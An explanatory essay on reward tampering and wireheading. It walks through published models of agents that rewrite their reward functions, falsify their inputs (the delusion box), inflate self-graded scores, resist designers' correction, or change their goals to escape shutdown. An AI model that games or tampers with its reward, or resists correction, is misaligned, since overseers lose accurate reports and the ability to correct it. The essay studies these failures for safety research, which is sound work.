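# Reward short-circuiting in AI systems: what happens when a system can change its own reward

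## How reward reaches an AI system and where it can be changed

Engineers build or train some AI systems to increase a numerical score, called a reward, that stands in for a task such as cleaning floors or winning games. Reward short-circuiting is a possible failure in which a system raises its score by altering the process that produces it, so that the score no longer depends on doing the task.

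*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning program that receives more reward the less dirt it observes. The reward is a number stored in the computer's memory. If the program can inspect and change that memory while it runs, it can increase the number by cleaning, or it can leave the dirt where it is, find the right memory address and write in the highest reward value.

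Whether a real system would do this depends a good deal on how it chooses its actions. A precise explanation requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

### Agents, rewards and totals

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an *agent*, which makes the decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. The *reward function* is the rule or program that calculates the reward from information about what happened. In chess, a natural reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

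The agent's goal is a large total over time, which may mean passing up a reward now for more later. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the total from step $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the future is uncertain, the agent maximises the *expected* total: the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop. A reward of 1 at every step comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

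Suppose the cleaning program's rewards run from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program receives 0.5 per step for cleaning, because some dirt always comes back. Cleaning forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose also that editing the memory address takes one step, and that the program receives 0 during that step and 1 on every later step. That plan is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so an agent that ranks plans by the reward it expects to receive will edit the address. The 9 is the plan's *observed reward*, which is what the system actually gets. Its *intended reward*, which is what the system would get if the reward process measured what the designers want, is 0.

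More generally, if honest work earns a reward of $r$ per step and the edit takes $n$ steps without reward, editing is the better choice whenever $\gamma^n > r$. With the figures above, editing is worthwhile if it takes at most six steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99, so that the agent looks further ahead, increases that limit to 68. But if honest cleaning already earns 0.95 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, even a one-step edit isn't worthwhile. In this crude model, at least, the incentive to edit is greatest for farsighted agents with hard tasks.

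The discussion so far assumes that the agent can edit its reward, which the standard theory rules out. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The boundary between the two marks the limit of the agent's control, so a robot may carry its reward computation inside its body. When the agent is a program running on a real computer, engineers have to prevent it from writing to its own reward, and the equations above offer no protection if the engineers fail.

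### Where the agent can interfere

A cleaning robot's reward is produced in stages. A camera takes an image of the floor, a reward program turns the image into a number, and the number goes to the agent or to the algorithm that trains it. Often nobody can write a good reward program by hand, so engineers train one. People give feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts at a task, and a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements. This adds a stage in which human opinions shape the reward function itself.

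Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, identify three points on this route where an agent can interfere: the reward function, the feedback that trains it, and its inputs. They illustrate the first two with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

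For *reward function tampering*, Everitt and Hutter add two special tiles to the grid. The tiles hold the reward function's weights for diamonds and rocks, initially +1 and −1, and stepping on a tile flips the sign of that tile's weight. The strategy with the highest observed reward is to flip the rock weight to +1 and move every diamond and rock within reach into the goal area. One diamond and one rock then yield an observed reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

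In the version for *feedback tampering*, the agent starts with no information about what the user wants and has to ask. It can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of both rocks and diamonds. If the reward model takes all feedback at face value, the agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a user trains a robot's reward model by pressing a button on the robot's head, and the robot bangs its head against a wall to press the button itself.

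*Input tampering* leaves the function and its training alone and falsifies what goes in, as when a robot glues a picture in front of its camera so that the room looks finished. (The best-known thought experiment here is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.)

Everitt and Hutter use diagrams to explain why an agent would try to change one of these points and not another. Each quantity is a node, and each causal influence is an arrow. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if arrows lead from one of its actions to that quantity and from there to its reward. Majha and colleagues use similar diagrams to show that an agent gains a great deal by corrupting a camera if the agent's reward depends on what the camera reports, but nothing if the reward depends directly on the true state of the room. Real reward functions nearly always depend on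 measurements, because a program cannot score a room without measuring it somehow.

Majha and colleagues also simulated the idea using AIXIjs, a program that approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The agent moves around a grid 7 to 20 cells wide and normally looks for a tile that dispenses reward. A second, blue tile replaces the reward signal with the largest number feasible in the programming language, about $10^{16}$. They also built versions of the blue tile that rewrite the reward function or the agent's observations. Agents with limited planning power did not always spot the opportunity, but they took it consistently when given a long enough planning horizon. I think this adds little to the arithmetic of the previous section, since the experimenters put the tile on the board and the planner counts whatever reward comes after it. The result does confirm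 that nothing in an ordinary reward-maximising planner stops it from taking such an opportunity.

### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

A system can also collect undeserved reward without interfering with anything. In a well-known case that Majha and colleagues cite, an AI meant to play a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and collect the same reward repeatedly instead of heading for the finish line. The reward function worked exactly as written, but its programmers had specified the wrong thing to reward.

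Everitt and Hutter use *reward gaming* for cases where an agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and *reward tampering* for cases where it modifies that process. *Reward hacking* covers both. They describe a tampering agent as changing its objective to match reality, when an agent would normally change reality to match its objective.

Gaming and tampering need different remedies. Better specification helps against gaming. If the stray reward is removed from the boat race, the agent has no reason to circle. But better specification does not help against tampering, because an agent that can overwrite the reward function can overwrite even a perfect one. A remedy for gaming can also create a new way to tamper. Everitt and Hutter regard continuous human feedback as a promising way to correct a badly written reward, because the user can object as soon as the agent starts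 exploiting a flaw. But an agent whose reward depends on that feedback has a reason to influence the person who gives it.

The line between tampering and gaming is blurry when a system changes its inputs. A robot that puts a picture over its lens has changed something on the path from the world to the reward. But it has left the reward program untouched and exploited the fact that the program scores images rather than rooms, which resembles gaming. Everitt and Hutter count this as tampering, and they still did in the 2021 revision of their paper with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. The revision reduces the original three types of tampering to two by treating feedback tampering as function tampering, on the view that corrupting the training of a reward function changes the function.

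An older word for short-circuiting, *wireheading*, comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electric current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. In an account quoted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, Olds describes a rat that pressed a lever to stimulate its brain about once every five seconds, and a rat that had gone 24 hours without food but stopped where the current came on and never went on to the food. The data are more mixed than retellings, which tend to say that the animals forgot food and sleep altogether. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. A rat with an electrode in the septal area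 pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. The analogy with AI is also looser than it looks, because the rats only learned to use a lever that the experimenters had wired to their brains.

AI researchers borrowed the word *wireheading* without agreeing on what it covers. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use it for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. They exclude *self-modification*, in which an agent changes its own policy, code or *utility function* (its ranking of possible histories, which need not be a signal it receives). A chess program that resets its utility function to a constant has therefore not wireheaded in their sense. Majha and colleagues define wireheading as corrupting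 the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward, which includes what the chess program does. The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper applies the word to changes in the reward function's code or output.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies language models that grade their own work. It defines wireheading as manipulating how rewards are computed or observed, and classes it as a subset of reward hacking. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading as separate from gaming, which they call specification gaming, and conjecture that the two together cover all the ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's.

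Some of this is only labelling, but I think some of it comes from an unsettled question about where the agent ends. The same edit to the same file can be described in two ways. The 2016 paper places the utility function inside the agent, so rewriting it is self-modification. Everitt and Hutter's account of function tampering places the reward function in the environment, as a program running on a computer near the agent.

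### What the number does next

An altered reward can have quite different effects depending on what uses it, and arguments about short-circuiting often slide between three situations without notice.

The cleaning program was an example of the first, a *planning agent*, which reads a reward while it acts. Such an agent predicts the reward each plan would bring and carries out the best one. If its model of the world includes the possibility of tampering, it can plan to tamper without ever having done so before. It can also learn to tamper by accident. Everitt and Hutter point out that many planners learn to predict reward from the rewards they have observed. If such an agent happens to cross the special tiles a couple of times, its model may come to predict high reward there, and the agent will then return on purpose. Most of the formal results on tampering concern planning agents, which Everitt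 and Hutter model as learning throughout their lives, with no separate training period.

Language models usually do have a separate training period, and for a *model in training* the reward serves a different purpose. In Africa and Ting's procedure, a simple example, the model writes an answer and the answer is scored. The training algorithm subtracts a running average of past scores from this score and uses the difference to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. If the average is 0.4, an answer that scores 1 has a difference of +0.6 and becomes more likely in future, while an answer that scores 0.3 has a difference of −0.1 and becomes less likely. The procedure does not require the model to read the score, represent it or aim at it.

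The training algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, which makes tampering harder to start. The model has to tamper at least once in training, by chance or because of something it learned earlier. The algorithm then reinforces whatever led to the high reward, which may make tampering easier to sustain. The update rule alone does not determine whether the resulting system is *reward-seeking*, meaning that it acts in order to be scored well, or has a set of habits that earlier scores reinforced.

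The weights of a *deployed model* no longer change, so if a model working as a programming agent alters the file that records its test results, nothing reinforces the act. The model may still do it because training left it with the habit, or because its instructions tell it to reach a passing score, which makes the score part of the task as the model interprets it. Africa and Ting raise the further possibility that a model that understands its own circumstances might inflate its grades because people use them to decide how far to trust it or whether to deploy it. They note that their experiments do not test this. Cutting the link between the score and the weights would not be enough to stop such a model, because it would be trying to influence the decisions that people base on the score.

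## Whether an agent would rewrite its own goal

The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses a running example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with a program that always returns 1.

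The agent has a reason to send the command, since no utility function in the paper can return more than 1, but it also has a reason not to, since an agent whose utility no longer depends on how the game goes will probably lose it. Its choice depends on which utility function it is designed to use when evaluating the future, and whether it is designed to take into account that a changed agent will play differently.

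### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by having each action combine an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will use next, which can be the one it already has. In a parallel version, the agent picks its next policy directly. A program that plays differently as it learns has not modified itself in this sense, because a single policy specifies what it does after every possible history.

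The agent's powers in the model are deliberately exaggerated. It can make any modification at any time without giving anything up. The model also assumes that the agent's moves affect the outside world but the modifications themselves do not, and that no utility function assigns positive or negative value to a modification in itself. The exceptions to the main result depend on these two assumptions.

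Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at step $t$, $h_k$ for the record of moves and observations up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ for the discount rate. $Q$ is the value that the agent assigns to an action at step $t$. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function that it will have at that point:

$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

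An *ignorant* agent judges the whole future by its present function, but overlooks the effect of a modification on its later choices:

$$Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

A *realistic* agent also judges by its present function, and foresees that effect:

$$Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

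The formulas differ in two places. The function inside the sum is either $u_{k+1}$, which the agent can change, or $u_t$, the one it has now. The subscript on the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ shows how the agent predicts the future. Under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$, the agent predicts that its present policy will pick every later move, even after a modification that would replace that policy. Under $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$, it predicts that each move will come from whichever policy it has by then.

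In the chess case, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and suppose that honest play averages a reward of 0.5 per step. Suppose the rewritten agent averages only 0.05 by the original reward function, because it has no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one, or even a legal move to gibberish. The agent can make a good move in the same step as the rewrite, so only later steps affect the comparison. Counting from the next step, an average reward of $r$ per step is worth $10r$.

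| Agent | Function that judges later steps | Policy that the agent expects to choose later moves | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in use at each step | The present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one in use at each step | 5 | 0.5 |

So the hedonistic agent sends the command, the realistic agent does not, and the ignorant agent has no preference. Since every figure is an average multiplied by 10, a different discount rate would change the sizes of the numbers but not their order. The discount rate mattered more for the cleaning program, because its edit took time and the program favored the edit only if it looked far enough ahead. The cleaning program otherwise valued its future much as a hedonistic agent does, by adding up whatever numbers would appear in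 memory, regardless of what rule would produce them.

### What the theorems prove

The arithmetic carries over to the general case. Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of agent.

Let $u'$ be the utility function that always returns 1. Theorem 14 shows that, for the hedonistic agent, a policy that installs $u'$ at every step has a value at least as high as any other policy's, whatever moves it makes on the board. No utility function returns more than 1, so no future can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and installing $u'$ reaches that limit. A policy that keeps the original utility function could match this only by earning 1 at every step.

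The theorem holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how badly it will play, because its new function will rate the bad play highly. In the worst case, the agent becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to run with its new function. They add that the hedonistic agent might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two plans make the same move in the world and differ only in the accompanying modification, the agent expects its present policy to choose all later moves under both. The modification itself does not affect the world or enter the utility function, so the agent predicts the same future under both plans and values them equally. It could therefore make a ruinous change by accident.

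An ignorant agent is exactly indifferent to modifying itself only if doing so takes no turns or other resources. If the rewriting command used up a turn at chess, the agent would avoid it, but only to save the turn. Everitt and colleagues also count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would take the route into the rock whenever it looked slightly shorter. The name "ignorant" is a bit misleading, because the rover's model of the world could include the damage. The rover would still plan as though its undamaged policy would be in control afterwards.

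The main result, Theorem 16, is about the realistic agent. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that do no harm by that function, for example to make the same decisions with less computation.

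The proof is by induction on time steps. The initial policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose that the policy in use at step $t$ is also optimal, and that the agent is considering a replacement that would take a suboptimal action after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting the replacement has strictly lower expected value than keeping the initial policy. An optimal policy therefore doesn't pick the replacement, so the policy at step $t+1$ is also optimal.

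Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this is nearly a tautology, since an agent that maximises its original utility, with all effects counted, will do well by its original utility. The theorem also shows that *every* optimal policy is safe in this sense. Hibbard's 2012 result showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it has disastrous optimal policies too, and a designer cannot choose which one the agent follows.

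The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. Suppose a chess-playing agent always opens with the king's pawn. A modification that would ruin its play after a queen's pawn opening would not lower the value it expects, because it will never play that opening, so an optimal policy may accept the change. Everitt and colleagues remark that this should never affect what the agent does. That is correct within the model, but if an operator made the first move for the agent, or a fault sent the wrong move, the agent would be in a position that the theorem does not cover.

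A realistic agent also protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a badly written one, so it resists designers who try to correct it. Designers often want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, but a realistic agent then has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Designers also often make an agent try unfamiliar moves now and then to learn about the world. A realistic agent may remove that habit, because such moves usually lower its expected score.

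### Omohundro's case for goal preservation

The 2016 paper was partly a response to an older, broader claim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) illustrate the reasoning in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* with a system that makes paperclips and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. Switching would probably result in fewer, so the system is likely to keep its goal.

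Omohundro applied this to wireheading, using his own example of a chess machine. Yampolskiy quotes the passage in his 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. The machine's utility is the total number of games it will win, and a counter in its memory keeps track. The machine could raise the counter directly, but it predicts that a version of itself that did so would spend its time incrementing a number and win no more games. This is a poor outcome by its present standard, so Omohundro expects the machine to work hard to prevent it.

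This machine values the future the way the realistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive arises only if the agent can predict the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Omohundro largely assumes both conditions. The ignorant agent fails the first and the hedonistic agent fails the second.

A third condition, which Omohundro pointed out in a conference talk the same year, is that the utility function must describe what the designers want to happen in the world. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess robot with a register that records its wins. If the robot's utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it has no reason to play chess. Likewise, in the paper, the machine resists only if its internal model represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. This is difficult because,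 although a programmer can define a register in one line, a definition of winning that no fake could satisfy has to distinguish a real game from every convincing imitation.

Omohundro gave a reason to expect systems to become suitably rational. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. A system that examines and improves itself will therefore have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it will behave as though it maximises a single utility function. But a hedonistic agent with good foresight can also be perfectly consistent. It aims for whatever function it has at each moment to return a high value, and removing circular preferences does not turn that aim into a preference for winning at chess.

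Miller and colleagues deny that wireheading is an exception to goal preservation. They write that if an agent drops its apparent goal and manipulates an internal gauge of progress, then people were wrong about its goal, which was always to maximise the number on the gauge. The hedonistic agent fits this description well enough. But this defence makes goal preservation much less useful as a prediction. An observer who watches a machine play excellent chess for years cannot tell from this whether it values winning or the number in its register, and Omohundro's argument leads to opposite predictions in the two cases.

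Yampolskiy worries that a system might move from one case to the other. An intelligent agent that fully understands its own design could conclude that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and then pick an easy one. This does not follow from self-understanding alone, because a realistic agent that inspected its own code would find a procedure that ranks plans by their consequences for chess. The easy goal is worthless by that ranking. The worry applies to an agent whose design was hedonistic from the start, or ambiguous enough to be read either way.

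Yampolskiy quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could revise its own heuristics and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had effectively stopped working. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Nothing in the account suggests that Eurisko first checked how many discoveries the new rule would produce. The anecdote shows that a program can be able to rewrite its goal without judging the change by the old goal, though one case from an early program can't show how advanced systems will behave.

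### When changing a goal serves the goal

Even a realistic agent can have good reason to change its utility function, and Omohundro lists three such cases in the talk. The agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing the value zero. The agent might delete parts of a very large function to save memory, if it expects never to need them. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and let its rivals see the change so they leave it alone. Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely in practice and the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, the most interesting.

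Miller and colleagues develop the third exception at length, beginning with an argument that no such case is possible. Let $\pi$ be the best behaviour by the old function and $\pi'$ the best behaviour by the new one. If adopting the new function led to better results by the old function, then $\pi'$ would beat $\pi$ by the old function, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ was best. And if $\pi'$ were better, the agent could follow it while keeping its old function.

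The argument that an agent would keep its goal fails when others can see the function that defines that goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything the victim cares about unless the victim's values change. The victim cannot fake the change, because the villain can check. The best course by the victim's old values therefore includes replacing them.

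Theorem 16 assumes that the world responds to an agent's moves but never to its modifications. This is false when a scanner can inspect the agent or a rival can read its source code, so the theorem no longer applies. The agent is still as realistic as before, since it judges by its present function and foresees the effects of the change, but those effects now include how other agents will treat it.

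Bargaining is a simple case in which an agent can gain by rewriting its own goal. Two agents have to split $100, and both get nothing if they cannot agree. Suppose one of them visibly rewrites its utility function so that it would suffer an enormous loss from accepting less than $80. The other agent now does better to take $20 than to hold out. The first agent therefore gains by the measure of its old utility function, which depended only on money. If both agents make the same change, they both get nothing, so the advantage depends on what the other agent has done.

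Promises work in a similar way. An agent offers Alice a reward for cooperating, but once she has cooperated, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, she cooperates and it gives her the reward. Miller and colleagues make the same point about threats and blackmail, arguing that a blackmailer has little reason to target an agent whose utility function ranks giving in as the worst possible outcome.

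They also tell a story in which the AI's survival is at stake. The programmers of a paperclip-making AI become nervous and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would suspect that it will break the promise once it no longer fears them. It could pretend to change, but it would probably get caught. So it actually rewrites its goal, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to the programmers' wishes. Some invented numbers show when this makes sense. If the AI has a 40% chance of surviving with its goal intact and would certainly survive after the change, its expected output is 0.4 of its full output of paperclips if it keeps the goal and 0.5 if it changes it.

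According to Miller and colleagues, most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function have three features. The agent expects the change to serve its existing function better, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can observe at least part of its function. Without the last two, the agent has little reason to change. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than anything around it would have no one to bargain with and would probably keep its goal. For agents fighting for survival, however, Miller and colleagues suggest that nearly all the weight of an agent's utility function might shift towards influencing its rivals. They reach this conclusion only for cases where competitors have equal technology, falling slightly behind is fatal, and no one coordinates. They raise only as a possibility that all such agents would end up with the same function.

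A series of sensible changes can also end badly. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third, stronger AI then threatens war unless both learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser has now reversed its goal in two voluntary steps, each of which looked like an improvement when it was taken. It could have guarded against this by making its first change rule out any later change that was bad for paperclips, but an ally would trust it less with that restriction in place.

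*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says a chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. But it says a system that had run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep part of its goals than lose everything.

None of these bargains gives the chess agent a reason to send its command. In each bargain, the agent gives up part of what it values, or adds a new value, because someone else will respond in a way that helps its original goal. The interface does not respond to the agent's new utility function. A function that always returns 1 would also leave the agent with no interest in chess, so any response would have to lead to a great many extra wins to make up for that.

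### What the agent has to know

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The assumption is harmless for a command that sets the utility function to 1, because anyone can see what the command does by reading it. The effects of most changes that would make an AI system more capable are much harder to work out.

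Yampolskiy makes this point using a thought experiment of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that the pill would lead to deaths. Yampolskiy objects that real pills do not come with such a clear account of their effects. If an agent can predict the consequences of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy, one decision in a hundred will be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will go astray as soon as someone turns it on.

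The trillions are hard to justify. Very few of a machine's decisions need to involve its own goal, and when one does, the machine can usually leave the goal unchanged. If it wrongly rejects a good modification, it loses only the improvement. But the error rate is still worrying over far fewer decisions. If each modification an agent accepts has an independent 1% chance of damaging its goal, the chance that all of them were safe falls to about one half after 69 modifications.

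The odds can be much worse if safe modifications are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 candidates are safe and the agent judges each one correctly 99% of the time, it will accept about 10 safe candidates and about 10 of the 990 harmful ones. About half of the modifications it installs will then damage its goal.

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an agent aware of its own limits might decide not to improve itself at all, in order to protect its goals. The improved system might not share those goals, and the original would then have created a powerful competitor. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a capable system will improve itself as soon as it can, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

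Salib gives two reasons why a successor given the same objective might still not serve the original system's goals. First, goals often refer to their owner. If an AI values the paperclips it makes itself, copying that goal exactly into another machine creates a rival for the same steel. Second, a trained system may not have adopted the objective its designers trained it on. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have come to value bending metal into the right shape. A successor trained on the same objective might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. It would make more paperclips, but it would not pursue what the original values.

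Salib supports the second answer with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI in a virtual environment where it needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. The result shows that training can instil a goal other than the one it rewards. Salib's conclusion also requires that an AI would recognise the same danger in its own successor and hold back, which the experiment does not show.

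Salib argues that this recognition will come early. Most people can grasp why a more capable AI might be dangerous, but few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has worked out how to reliably give an AI the goals they choose. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, then for a time they will be able to improve themselves and will understand the risk, but won't know how to remove it. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AI systems. Human developers, however, can go on building stronger systems whatever the existing ones prefer.

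The argument also moves rather quickly from the risk that an upgrade would damage the agent's goal to the conclusion that the agent would refuse it. A realistic agent would accept the upgrade if the odds were favourable. The chess agent's honest play is worth 5. An upgrade that raised its average from 0.5 to 0.8 a step would be worth 8 if it left the goal intact and 0.5 if it destroyed the goal. With a probability $p$ of destruction, the upgrade is worth $8 - 7.5p$, which is more than 5 as long as $p$ is below 0.4, so the agent should accept quite a serious risk to its goal.

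The agent's choice also depends on whether it expects to be replaced. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models when better ones arrive. If the chess agent expects this, and its future without the upgrade is worth only 1, it should accept the upgrade at any risk below about 93%. Salib also accepts that some improvements, such as faster hardware, put the goal in comparatively little danger, though he suggests that a large enough increase in speed could change a system's priorities. His argument is strongest for an agent that is unlikely to be replaced and can improve only by retraining itself in ways it cannot predict.

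### What a faithful agent can still do

Even with perfect knowledge and a fixed utility function, the realistic agent in the chess example can still take a short cut. It refuses to replace its utility function, but that function returns the latest reward, which comes from the program that runs the chessboard. Suppose the agent can change that program to give a reward of 1 at every step. By its current utility function, it expects 10 from making the change and 5 from playing honestly, so it has no reason to refuse.

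Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem shows that the agent will not change its utility function, but not that it will leave the function's inputs alone. The difference is easy to miss because the agent gets a perfect score without playing chess whether it sends the command or alters the chessboard program.

Omohundro claimed that almost all systems would guard their utility functions from modification and "their utility measurement systems from corruption". The second half of the claim is plausible for the chess machine that values games won, because altering the board program wins no games. The machine will predict this as long as its model of the world distinguishes a win from a report of a win. But for an agent whose utility is the latest reward, a false report of a win provides as much utility as a true one.

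## Feeding the reward function false inputs

An agent that controls the inputs to its reward function can increase its reward without changing the function itself, so preventing changes to the function does not help.

Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. The car therefore stops driving. The rule that rewards arrival is sensible, and the car has not changed it.

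Everitt and Hutter judge tampering by the relationship between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers with its inputs if it pushes that relationship outside the range the designers intended. Putting a photograph over a robot's camera lens counts because the image no longer depends on the state of the floor, even though the camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it. Turning the robot's head also changes what the camera shows, but this is harmless.

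The 2021 revision of their paper adapts the rocks-and-diamonds grid to this problem. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes, one for each tile it can see, and then walking to the goal area, without needing to move the one real diamond.

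### The delusion box

The standard thought experiment on false inputs is the *delusion box* from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before they reach it. It sits between the agent and an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about. Each action combines an ordinary move in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. The inner environment produces an observation, the program transforms it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

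The agents in the paper are idealised agents similar to AIXI. They consider every computable environment that fits what they have seen so far and weight each one by a prior probability. The reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to set the reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

The agent may not be sure that it has such a box, and Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be to choose to use it. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to having the box, and let $r$ be the average reward per step it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a plan's value here is its average reward per step over the agent's planning period.

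If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. If the box does not exist, it gets at least 0. The value of trying is therefore at least $P$. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so the value of abstaining is at most

$$P r + (1 - P) = 1 - P(1 - r)$$

Trying is certainly better once $P > 1 - P(1 - r)$, which rearranges to

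$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that expects no reward from honest work ($r = 0$) will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 0.5. This threshold rises to about 0.67 at $r = 0.5$ and about 0.91 at $r = 0.9$. An agent that already earns a perfect reward has nothing to gain from using the box.

These figures are upper bounds, and the agent may switch at a much lower $P$. The derivation assumes the worst case for trying and the best case for abstaining. Suppose instead that honest work earns $r$ whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying then has an expected reward of $P$, so the agent switches when $P$ exceeds $r$, which is never higher than Ring and Orseau's threshold. If a failed attempt still earns some reward, the threshold falls further. An agent that earns 0.5 honestly and 0.4 when an attempt fails should try as soon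 as $P$ is above one in six.

Careful self-modification does not prevent this. A Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Ring and Orseau note that it would use the box too. Using the box counts as an improvement if improvement is measured by the reward received.

### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with three others that differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look. They support their claims with informal arguments, which they deliberately do not call theorems.

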